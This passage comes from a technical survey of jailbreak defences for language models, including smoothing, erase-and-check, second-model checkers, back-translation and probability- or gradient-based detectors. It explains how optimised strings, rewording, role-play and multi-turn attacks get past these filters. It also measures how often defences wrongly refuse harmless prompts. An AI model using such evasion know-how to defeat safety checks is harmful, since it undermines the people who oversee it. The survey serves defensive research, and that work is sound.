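In the same tests, SmoothLLM cut Vicuna's IFEval accuracy to 19.8%, so the newer method affects ordinary users much less. The newer method has a smaller lead over SemanticSmooth, which on Vicuna let through 22% of automated rewrites and scored 35.4% on IFEval.

Both defences were much weaker against a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The attack still succeeded 38% of the time on Vicuna and Qwen with disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, and Lin and colleagues didn't test an adaptive version of the attack. All four target models were also old by May 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

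The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a bound on the vote. To stop an attack with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, it is enough that

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. The exact binomial sum requires only about 0.70, so the bound is quite loose. With fewer than six copies, the bound would require an impossible $\alpha$ above 1. It therefore gives no guarantee for the two-copy version that Lin and colleagues offer to reduce computation, although that version cut the success rate of optimised strings on Llama 2 from 49% to 1% or less. The bound also doesn't give the actual $\alpha$ for any given attack, which is harder to find than the required value.

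Like paraphrasing, all four methods only help if the target refuses the plain harmful request that remains once the attack is broken.

### Calls, delay and computing

The table counts tokens as well as calls because RA-LLM's checks are very short. The figures are for a harmless question of 30 tokens and an answer of 300. They leave out judge calls and assume that the target model does any rewriting.

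| Defence | Target calls | Tokens the target writes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 300 |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 10 | 3,000 |
| RA-LLM, 20 copies | 1 full and 20 short | 500 |
| SemanticSmooth, 10 copies | 20 | 3,300 |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, 10 copies | 21 | 3,600 |

SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth have to finish at least one answer to an altered prompt, because the user will receive it, so they can't cut every answer short as RA-LLM does.

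Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. A graphics processor spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and can process several texts each time it reads them. This fits Robey and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, where SmoothLLM with insertions took 3.5 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the time rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.7 seconds with no defence to 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 with ten, which suggests that little of the work ran in parallel.

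On a busy service, the ten copies also take up capacity that could have gone to other users. Running all the copies at once can increase the total computation. RA-LLM, for example, normally stops checking after the fifth refusal, but stopping early saves little if all 20 checks start together.

Some steps also have to wait for others. In disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, the target can't answer a copy until a model has rewritten it, and it answers the original prompt only after the vote. A developer could start that last answer early and discard it if the vote blocks the prompt, which saves time but wastes computing on blocked prompts. Either way, the service has to hold the answer back until the vote is over, so the user can't watch it appear word by word from the start, as most chatbots allow.

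## Erase-and-check: a guarantee that needs many checks

The guarantees for SmoothLLM and similar voting defences depend on how easily random changes break an attack, which the defender has to measure for each kind of attack. Erase-and-check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), needs no such measurement because it tries every deletion up to a fixed size instead of a random sample.

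The method needs a safety filter, which can be any program that labels text as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The program deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last $d$. The filter checks each shortened version.
3. If the filter flags any version, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the target model answers the original prompt.

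Erase-and-check calls the target model at most once, and only with the unaltered prompt, so it can't garble an answer as SmoothLLM can. It is black-box, and it counts as multi-query because the filter runs many times.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to the end.

1. The program receives $P + \alpha$ and deletes every possible number of tokens from 1 to $d$ from the end.
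2. One of those deletions removes exactly $\alpha$, which leaves $P$.
3. The filter therefore checks the plain request at some point. If it flags $P$, the user gets a refusal.

It makes no difference what the string contains or how the attacker found it. Some filters don't always give the same answer to the same text, and for those the guarantee is about probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{the defence blocks } P + \alpha] \ge \Pr[\text{the filter flags } P] \quad \text{if } |\alpha| \le d.$$

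The guaranteed detection rate, called certified accuracy, is the share of plain harmful requests that the filter flags, so a defender can work it out without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to label prompts, flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing.

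The guarantee is this strong because a prompt is blocked if even one of its shortened versions is flagged. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the same versions, with $d = 20$, could not guarantee detecting strings longer than ten tokens. They argue that a vote is unnecessary because attackers only want harmful prompts to look safe, and users have no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful.

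### Attacks outside the guarantee

If the filter misses a plainly worded request, the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Certified accuracy therefore depends heavily on the test requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 91% detection on requests from a public benchmark, but only 24% on new ones that gave a plausible professional reason. With a filter like that, the theorem would still hold, but would guarantee detection of only about a quarter of the new requests.

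*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics to look for gaps in filters. The researchers trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text and recorded the final-layer activations for 10,000 toxic examples. They then drew boxes around these points and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. Every classifier had boxes containing points that it would label as safe. But the boxes also include empty space between the examples, and the researchers couldn't turn the points back into text, so some of the gaps may not match any real prompt.

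The guarantee also covers at most $d$ added tokens, so an attacker who knows $d$ can add one more. If the attacker adds tokens only at the end, the defender can respond by erasing tokens one at a time from the end until only the first remains. This takes as many checks as the prompt has tokens. A limit on prompt length would keep that number manageable, but checking more fragments creates more chances for a filter error.

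The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, because the proof needs the original request to appear in the prompt word for word. If the attacker translates the request or works it into a story, deleting parts of the prompt won't recover the original. The filter might still flag one of the shortened versions.

Pratap and colleagues tested this with their 100 fluent jailbreaks on six models, deleting up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, starting from the end. The average attack success rate was 13.2% at every depth, compared with 13.3% without the defence. Some results for single models are odd. For example, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11%, although a defence that only blocks prompts can't make the target comply more often. Random variation or a different implementation may explain this. The clearest finding is that deeper deletion didn't help, even when it removed an average of 198 tokens.

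### Counting the checks

Deleting from the end doesn't help if the attacker puts the extra text somewhere else, so Kumar and colleagues describe three modes: suffix mode for text at the end, insertion mode for one continuous block anywhere, and infusion mode for single tokens scattered through the prompt. The same proof works for all three, as long as the program tries every deletion of the relevant kind.

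For a prompt of $n$ tokens, including any that the attacker added, the number of checks is

$$\text{suffix: } d+1 \qquad \text{insertion: } 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d}(n-j+1) \qquad \text{infusion: } \sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}.$$

The table gives the results for a prompt of 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph.

| Mode | Checks if $d = 3$ | Checks if $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 4 | 21 |
| Insertion | 298 | 1,811 |
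| Infusion | 166,751 | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

Optimised strings are often about 20 tokens long. Suffix mode can handle them with few checks and insertion mode with many more, but infusion mode can't handle them at all. Kumar and colleagues didn't know of any attack that scattered its tokens throughout the prompt, and included infusion mode to show that the method could extend to new threats. Insertion mode also needs far more checks if the attacker adds several separate blocks, with the number growing roughly as $(nd)^k$ for $k$ blocks.

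### How false alarms accumulate

Every check is another chance for the filter to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If it does so with probability $p$ on each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

If the filter had an error rate of 0.2% per check, the defence would block about 4.1% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 97% after 1,811. To keep that share at 1% over 166,751 checks, the filter could make only about one mistake in 17 million checks.

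Real checks aren't independent, because the versions of a prompt share most of their words. A filter that passes "How do I get candle wax out of a wool rug?" will almost certainly pass the same question without its question mark. If each check has a 0.2% error rate, the defence would block only 0.2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks if the filter made its mistakes on every version of the same prompts. However the mistakes are related, it would block at most $21 \times 0.2\% = 4.2\%$. The error rate may be higher on fragments than on complete questions, though.

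Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the checks are strongly correlated. In infusion mode with up to six deletions, the DistilBERT filter passed 119 of 120 harmless prompts. The average prompt in that test, about 14 tokens long, needs roughly 6,500 checks. If those checks were independent, that pass rate would require the filter to make only about one mistake per 800,000 checks.

Erase-and-check's guarantee makes some false alarms unavoidable, however good the filter is. Suppose a student asks "How do I make a bomb calorimeter?", meaning a laboratory device that measures the heat given off by burning something. Deleting the end of the question leaves "How do I make a bomb", which any good filter should flag. The defence then has to block the student's question, because it can't treat "calorimeter" differently from an attack string.

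Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

### Accuracy and running time

In suffix mode, Llama 2 passed more than 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT more than 98%, with up to 30 tokens deleted. An earlier version of the paper reported 94% for Llama 2 with 20 deletions. Kumar and colleagues later instructed Llama 2 to label very short or incomplete requests as not harmful, which probably helps with fragments. They also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts so that it would learn to pass them.

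DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 in suffix mode and up to 40 times faster in insertion mode. The experiments with Llama 2 stopped at 12 deletions in insertion mode and three in infusion mode. The table shows DistilBERT's results on one A100 GPU.

| Mode | Most tokens deleted | Harmless prompts passed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
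| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

These times would be much longer for many real prompts. The harmless test prompts had 8 to 30 tokens, so most ran out of tokens to delete, and insertion mode took hardly any longer with 30 deletions than with ten. In infusion mode with six deletions, a 100-token prompt would need about 1.3 billion checks.

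The harmless prompts were also easy to recognise. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for safe and useful prompts, which gave questions on topics such as Marie Curie and solar energy, while the harmful prompts asked for help with bombs and fraud. A classifier could separate the two sets without learning much about borderline requests. The safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest would be a harder test. Lin and colleagues list erase-and-check among the defences that reject harmful prompts well but tend to refuse harmless ones too.

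A later test, reported in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found larger drawbacks. With Llama-3-8B as the target, erase-and-check raised the time per prompt from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds and lowered accuracy on harmless prompts from 96.5% to 88.5%. It also reduced the success rate of optimised strings from 84.2% to 12.4%. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the paper names MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as its measure but elsewhere gives MMLU scores of about 68% for the same model.

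### Cheaper versions without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tested three shortcuts, all with DistilBERT as the filter:

- RandEC checks the full prompt and a random sample of the shortened versions.
- GreedyEC tries deleting each token in turn, keeps the deletion that raises the filter's harmfulness score most, and repeats.
- GradEC uses the filter's gradients to look for a harmful set of remaining tokens.

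GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the filter, by that weight. If $E(P)$ stands for the prompt's embeddings and $m$ for the weights, it searches for

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\text{filter}(E(P) \odot m),\ \text{harmful}\big).$$

The loss is low when the filter labels the weighted prompt as harmful. At each step, the program rounds the weights to 0 or 1, removes the tokens with weight 0 and runs the filter on the remaining text. GradEC needs full access to the filter but none to the target model, so it works with a closed target.

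| Version | Setting | Attacks caught | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | 30% of shortened versions | over 90% | under 0.03 s |
| GreedyEC | 9 rounds | over 94% | under 0.06 s |
| GradEC | 100 rounds | 76% | under 0.4 s |

The attacks were optimised strings of up to 20 tokens. Without any deletions, the longest strings got every harmful request past the filter. RandEC caught over 90% of them, even though it had only a 30% chance of checking the exact original request. The filter must therefore often flag a request that is missing a few words or still has part of the string attached.

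RandEC can't cause more false alarms than the full procedure in the same mode. GreedyEC wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts, and it works wherever the attacker puts the extra tokens. Nine rounds of GreedyEC on a 100-token prompt take fewer than 900 checks, while trying every set of up to nine deletions would take about two trillion. GradEC was the slowest and least accurate of the three.

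Kumar and colleagues tuned the attack strings to fool the filter, but not to survive the deletions. An attacker who knew about GreedyEC could look for a string that still worked after nine deletions, and no proof rules out such a string.

### Later guarantees against changed words

Erase-and-check assumes that the attacker only adds tokens. Later methods also cover an attacker who replaces up to a few words in the request.

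Chen and colleagues calculate guarantees for a detector that labels many randomly altered copies of a prompt. In one version, the program masks each token with probability $\beta$. If the attacker changes $r$ tokens, there is a $\beta^r$ chance that the mask hides all of them, in which case the changes have no effect. If the detector flags a share $p$ of the masked copies of the original request, it must therefore flag at least

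$$p-(1-\beta^r)$$

of the copies after the attack. Suppose the program masks 90% of tokens and the detector flags every copy of the original. After six changes, it still flags at least 53% of the copies. After seven, the guaranteed share is 48%, which is too low for a majority. Even this requires a detector that can recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words.

In tests on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues used random replacement tokens instead of masks. With GPT-4o as the detector, they could guarantee detection after an average of 2.02 changes anywhere in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and changes limited to an area at the end of the prompt, the average was 6.41.

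Cheng and colleagues claim much more for Certified Semantic Smoothing. Their method runs the model many times, each time hiding a random selection of the user's tokens, and takes a vote. It is white-box because the defender has to fine-tune the model and control which tokens the model can use. Calculating the guarantees took 100,000 samples. With 70% of tokens visible, the method cut the success rate of optimised strings from 84.2% to 1.2%, with a reported guarantee against an average of 14.6 changed tokens.

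That guarantee doesn't follow from their proof. If 70% of tokens are visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the samples, which in the worst case is enough to reverse the vote. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a sample contains none of the changed tokens. The proof requires the winning label to lead by more than $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem and the algorithm require only $1-2\rho$. Under the stricter condition, the method can't guarantee robustness to even one changed token when 70% of tokens are visible.

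With only 10% of tokens visible, the stricter condition would allow a guarantee against up to about six changes. But at that setting the model scored 34% on MMLU, compared with 68% with 70% of tokens visible. Guessing would score 25%.

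## DoubtProbe and SelfDefend: a second model checks the prompt

Erase-and-check doesn't change the user's prompt but may need thousands of checks. A checker that can judge a whole request needs far fewer checks. SelfDefend makes one checker call per prompt, and DoubtProbe makes four. Back-translation starts from the target model's draft answer rather than the prompt, and then queries the target again.

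| Defence | Calls to the target model | Calls to other models |
|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 1 | 1 |
| DoubtProbe | 1 | 4 |
| Back-translation | 2, or 1 if the target refuses at once | 1, or 0 if the target refuses at once |

SelfDefend and DoubtProbe count as single-query defences, but other models can do much of the computation. In DoubtProbe's main test, the checker had 72 billion parameters, as many as the target, so the four extra calls could easily take more compute than generating the answer.

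### SelfDefend: checking while the target answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, run the check and the answer at the same time:

1. The program sends the prompt to the target model and to a checker.
2. The target starts its answer, which the program holds back.
3. If the checker finds nothing harmful, it writes "No" and the program releases the answer.
4. Otherwise the checker quotes the harmful part, and the user gets a refusal that mentions it.

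The checker's instructions come in two versions. In the direct version, the checker must quote any part of the prompt that might break its safety rules. In the intent version, it must summarise the user's aim in one sentence and then judge the summary.

If the target needs $t_{\text{target}}$ seconds to finish its answer and the checker needs $t_{\text{check}}$ seconds, the complete answer is late by

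$$\max(0,\; t_{\text{check}} - t_{\text{target}}).$$

Suppose the target takes six seconds to explain how to get wax out of a rug, and the checker takes half a second. The complete answer arrives on time, although the first words may appear up to half a second late. The check delays the complete answer only if the answer is very short or the checker is slow.

Wang, Wu and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as both target and checker. In three of the four set-ups, more than 95% of harmless prompts had no extra delay. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 with the intent version, about 80% had none. On attacks, the average delay was 0.06 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 0.35 seconds with GPT-4. The delay was probably longer with GPT-4 because it often refused in a few words, which left less time for the check.

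They then trained small checkers by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on GPT-4's verdicts on about 39,000 prompts. These added an average of 0.01 seconds or less to harmless prompts. Across all their attacks and harmless prompts, the average delay was 0.03 seconds for the direct version and 0.08 for the intent version, compared with 0.51 for Llama Guard. Much of the difference is probably because the target had to wait for Llama Guard in this test. A service could run Llama Guard alongside the target too, although the target's work on blocked prompts would then be wasted.

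The table averages the attack success rates over ten sets of attacks.

| Target | No defence | Same model, direct | Same model, intent | Small checker, direct | Small checker, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 60% | 24% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 5% | 9% | 11% | 9% |

GPT-3.5 was a poor checker with the direct instructions, but did considerably better with the intent version, which had it summarise the request first. The intent version also did better against attacks that split a request into harmless-looking parts. With GPT-4 as the target, 58% of these attacks got past both the checker and the target when the small direct checker was used, compared with 17% when the small intent checker was used.

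An attack has to get past both models, so the target model can make up for a weak checker. The small direct checker, trained only on English prompts, missed 72% of harmful requests in Bengali. But GPT-4 without a defence answered only 8% of these Bengali requests, and 6% got past GPT-4 and the checker together.

The average success rate of automated attacks on GPT-3.5 with the small checkers rose from about 10% to 19% when the attacks searched against the whole system. In a harder test on Llama 2, Wang, Wu and colleagues tuned one string to get past the checker and another to jailbreak the target. The direct version of the checker let through 32% of these attacks, and the intent version let through 4%.

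GPT-4 answered 97.3% of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions without SelfDefend and between 94.6% and 97.0% with it. In a later study by an overlapping team, Wang, Ji and colleagues, the direct version of SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22.1% of the prompts in OR-Bench, which are harmless but look harmful.

### DoubtProbe: rebuilding the request

DoubtProbe, described in *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), also holds back the target's answer during the check. It looks for harmful requests that an attacker has scattered through code, lists or instructions. Yin and colleagues expect some pieces to go missing when a model summarises such a prompt and rebuilds it from the summary.

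1. The checker turns the prompt $Q$ into a structured summary $S$. This lists the task, the user's goal, each block of text, code or data, and any steps for decoding or assembling content.
2. A new call rebuilds the request from $S$ alone, which gives $\hat{Q}$.
3. A third call compares $Q$, $S$ and $\hat{Q}$, and blocks the prompt if $\hat{Q}$ has lost important details. It ignores whether the request is harmful.
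4. A fourth call judges whether $Q$ seeks harmful help, and whether $\hat{Q}$ hides or softens a harmful aim.

The first three calls make up the structural verification, and the fourth is the semantic audit. The user gets a refusal if either blocks the prompt.

Yin and colleagues support the structural part with a short proof. Let $f$ be the step that writes the summary and $\phi$ an important detail of a prompt. If

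$$f(Q_1) = f(Q_2) \quad\text{but}\quad \phi(Q_1) \ne \phi(Q_2),$$

no method that sees only the summary can restore the right detail for both prompts. This explains why lost details stay lost, but not why attacks should lose more of them than harmless prompts. In one successful example, DoubtProbe blocked an attack because the rebuilt request described three blocks of code only in general terms. Someone who pasted in three functions and wanted help with a bug might get a refusal for the same reason.

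### DoubtProbe's results

The main test used Qwen2.5-72B as both target and checker. It included 3,672 attack prompts in nine sets, almost all prepared in advance, and 1,580 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and an OR-Bench-style set. GPT-4o judged the answers to attacks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the system had refused a harmless request.

DoubtProbe's mean ASR was 0.033, or 3.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.019, or 1.9%. The mean gives each set of attacks equal weight. Six sets had an ASR of zero, so it comes from the other three:

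$$\frac{24.9 + 4.9 + 0.1}{9} \approx 3.3\%$$

The 24.9% is for role-play prompts, which succeeded 42.8% of the time without a defence. DoubtProbe did much better against strings found by random search, cutting their success rate from 83% to 0%, and against automated rewriting, cutting its success rate from 45% to 5%. The success rate of requests hidden in code tasks fell from 15% to 0.1%.

| Defence | Mean ASR | Harmless prompts refused | Extra time |
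|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | – |
| SelfDefend, direct | 14.5% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| SelfDefend, intent | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Self-reminder, revised wording | 9.7% | 1.1% | 22.2% |
| Goal prioritisation | 6.0% | 5.4% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 59.1% | 32.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 96.4% | 1,307% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The baseline results for Llama Guard 2 and SmoothLLM look wrong. Llama Guard 2 caused refusals on 71% of AlpacaEval prompts in DoubtProbe's tests, but passed 99% of them in Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests. SmoothLLM's refusal rate would fit a version that refuses after every "jailbreak" vote and uses a judge that only checks for refusal phrases. The comparison with these two baselines is therefore weak evidence for DoubtProbe.

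The harmless prompts may also have been too easy. Most of the defences, including DoubtProbe, refused fewer OR-Bench-style prompts than AlpacaEval prompts, although OR-Bench prompts are meant to look suspicious. SelfDefend's direct version refused 2.1% of the OR-Bench-style prompts, about a tenth of the rate that Wang, Ji and colleagues measured on OR-Bench, though the two tests used different checkers. When Yin and colleagues switched from Qwen to Llama-3.1-70B, DoubtProbe's false-positive rate rose to 4.6%, and its mean ASR was 4.4%.

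Yin and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. The merged version puts the safety judgement into the comparison call.

| Version | Mean ASR | Role-play | Automated rewriting | Code tasks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.3% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Structural verification only | 10.8% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Semantic audit only | 6.0% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
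| Merged | 4.8% | 32.1% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Structural verification stops nearly all the code attacks but has little effect on role-play, because summarising a story leaves it mostly intact. The semantic audit is better at catching fluent attacks.

On role-play attacks, the full system lowered the ASR by 17.9 points, more than its separate parts can explain. Structural verification alone lowered it by 0.5 points and the semantic audit alone by 10.2, so blocking a prompt when either one flags it should lower the ASR by at most 10.7 points. One possible reason for the larger drop is that the audit receives the rebuilt request only in the full system. Random variation may also have contributed.

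The 5% delay comes from a test of only five harmless and five harmful prompts, each timed three times. Self-reminders, which only add a little text to the prompt, appeared to cause a 22% delay, so differences in answer length or server load may have affected the timings. The figure also leaves out the extra computing needed for the checker to read the original prompt three times and write a summary, a rebuilt request and two verdicts. If the prompt contains a long document and the answer is short, the checker could easily finish after the target model.

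Yin and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks against the full system, using 100 harmful goals. Random changes to hand-written templates succeeded 4% of the time, automated rewriting 10%, and an evolutionary search 22%. These were existing attack programs that could try prompts against the defended system. None was redesigned to target DoubtProbe's summary step, so an attack that did so might do better.

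### Back-translation: guessing the request from the answer

A checker that reads the prompt is exposed to whatever disguise the attacker has written. Back-translation, introduced by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, works from the draft answer, which the attacker controls only indirectly:

1. The target answers the prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
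2. Another model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it. If several requests would fit, it picks the most harmful.
3. The target answers the guessed request.
4. If the target refuses this time, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

Back-translation is a multi-query defence because the target has to respond twice to any prompt it doesn't refuse at once. The steps also have to run one after another. With Vicuna-13B, the average time for a harmless prompt rose from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, much as RA-LLM does with its checks, cut this to 50 seconds.

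The table shows the success rate of automated rewriting on 50 harmful requests.

| Target | No defence | Back-translation | Back-translation, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 2% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 6% | 44% |

Back-translation can replace a harmless answer with a refusal if it infers the wrong prompt. Suppose a parent asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The model might infer from the answer that the prompt asked how to make a toxic gas. The target model would refuse that prompt, and the parent would not get the safety warning.

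To reduce such mistakes, Wang, Bai and colleagues test whether the guess fits the answer. If the first $N$ tokens of the answer are $O_1, \dots, O_N$ and the guessed request is $S'$, they calculate

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(O_i \mid S', O_1, \dots, O_{i-1}).$$

If $\ell$ is below −2, the answer is an unlikely response to the guess, so the program ignores the guess and returns the original answer. This test needs the target's token probabilities, so the version that includes it is grey-box. Vicuna's quality score on MT-Bench was 6.80 out of ten without a defence, 6.11 with back-translation and 6.34 with the test added. Back-translation without the test lowered GPT-3.5's score only from 8.71 to 8.60.

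Hong and colleagues found a far larger drop in instruction-following, of 60 points. This may be because their version returned the answer to the guessed request, which could easily omit a word limit or a required format.

### Reading the prompt or the answer

Checking the answer instead of the prompt takes longer, but it can avoid some false alarms, because a question that sounds dangerous often has a harmless answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard both ways. The attack success rate was about the same, 14.3% when WildGuard checked prompts and 15.8% when it checked answers, but checking answers wrongly blocked far fewer OR-Bench prompts.

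Neither position helped much against attacks spread over several turns. One automated multi-turn attack succeeded 91% of the time on undefended Llama-3-8B and at least 94% of the time with SelfDefend. WildGuard did no better, even when it could read the earlier turns along with the answer.

A developer can train a checker on the kinds of request that matter most to its service, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. This may reduce both misses and false alarms, but the developer still has to choose how readily the checker blocks a prompt.

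### Blocking and rewriting

Luo and Han separate guards, which block a prompt or an answer, from defences that modify the prompt or revise the answer. If $M$ is the target model, a blocking defence gives

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if the checker approves,} \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

while a defence that rewrites the prompt with some method $T$ gives $D(x) = M(T(x))$.

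With a blocking defence, someone who asks how to get candle wax out of a wool rug gets either the target's usual answer or a refusal. A defence that paraphrases the prompt might drop the word "wool", and the user could then get advice that suits cotton but damages the rug. Back-translation also writes a new request, but it counts as a blocking defence because the user never receives the answer to that request.

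The false-positive rate therefore measures nearly all the damage that a blocking checker does to harmless answers. For a rewriting defence, the developer also has to test answer quality. Users can see a wrongful refusal and try rewording the question, but they may not notice that the model has answered a slightly different one.

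## SPD, GradSafe and TERM: using the model's own computations

SelfDefend and DoubtProbe use a second model to process each prompt. The target model has to process the prompt anyway, and in doing so it computes many numbers that never appear in its answer. A defence that uses these numbers can add very little computation, but only someone with access to them can run it. The simplest such defence needs the target's token probabilities. Others need its gradients, or change its activations or weights.

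### SPD: probabilities at the start of the answer

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that jailbreaks change the token probabilities at the start of an answer. When a model starts to answer an ordinary question, one or two tokens usually have nearly all the probability, whereas after a successful jailbreak it is spread over more tokens.

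Their method, Single Pass Detection (SPD), takes the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions in the answer. If $p_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th highest probability at position $i$, the features for that position are

$$h_i = \left(-\ln p_{i,1},\; -\ln p_{i,2},\; \dots,\; -\ln p_{i,50}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 5.$$

The first feature is 0.11 when the top token has a probability of 0.9, and 1.20 when it has a probability of 0.3. The 250 numbers go into a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of examples.

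Training the classifier requires examples of jailbreaks that worked on the model it protects. Candogan and colleagues used 200 successful jailbreaks for Llama 2 and 590 for Vicuna, along with 400 harmless prompts for each model. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval and QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences that may contain the answer.

| | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings caught | 99.8% | 99.0% |
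| Evolved hand-written prompts caught | 100% | 95.8% |
| Automated rewriting caught | not tested | 79.3% |
| Persuasive rewording caught | not tested | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| QNLI prompts wrongly flagged | 0% | 11.7% |
| Time per prompt, SPD | 0.23 s | 0.36 s |
| Time per prompt, RA-LLM | 4.1 s | 4.4 s |
| Time per prompt, SmoothLLM | 19–20 s | 23–25 s |

SPD was nearly perfect on Llama 2, but on Vicuna it flagged about one harmless prompt in eight, which is too many for a general chatbot. Its overall detection rate on Vicuna was 93.7%, but 80% of the attacks in that test were of the two kinds it caught most easily.

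The times aren't quite comparable, because SPD's covers only the verdict, while SmoothLLM's covers ten complete answers, one of which goes to the user. Excluding that answer would cut SmoothLLM's time by about two seconds, but SPD would still be far faster.

The "single pass" in SPD's name means a single request to the model. Generating five tokens takes five forward passes, but the target model would run those passes anyway to answer a harmless prompt.

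### Why text isn't enough for SPD

An API that returns only text shows which token the model picked, but not its probability or the other 49 candidates. An answer that begins with "Sure" looks the same whether that token had a probability of 95% or 30%. A customer could estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times, but that would make SPD a multi-query defence, and the rarer tokens might never appear.

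Some APIs return a few probabilities along with the text. Candogan and colleagues could get the top five at each position from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so their grey-box version uses those five over the first 25 tokens.

| Target | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 78.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
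| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2% | 13.3% |

Using the smaller set of probabilities made no real difference on Llama 2 but lowered the detection rate on Vicuna by about 15 points. The GPT-4 figure comes from only 40 attacks, of which SPD caught all 25 evolved prompts and nine of the 15 optimised strings. A simpler check, in which GPT-4 judged its own answers, caught 23 of the 40 attacks but flagged only 1% of harmless prompts.

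### GradSafe: gradients on the weights

GradSafe (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the prompt with the answer "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. For a harmful prompt, the change would have to undo some of the model's safety training. Xie and colleagues therefore expected the gradients for different harmful prompts to be similar on certain weights, which they call safety-critical parameters.

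1. The defender computes gradients for two harmful and two harmless reference prompts, each paired with "Sure".
2. The program splits the gradients into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices for Llama-2-7B. It keeps the slices where the harmful prompts agree with each other much more than with the harmless ones, which leaves about 200,000.
3. For each new prompt, it computes the gradients again and compares them with the average for the harmful reference prompts.

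If $K$ is the set of slices it kept, $g_k(x)$ is the new prompt's gradient on slice $k$ and $\bar g_k$ is the harmful average, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \cos\big(g_k(x),\, \bar g_k\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. GradSafe flags a prompt that scores above 0.25.

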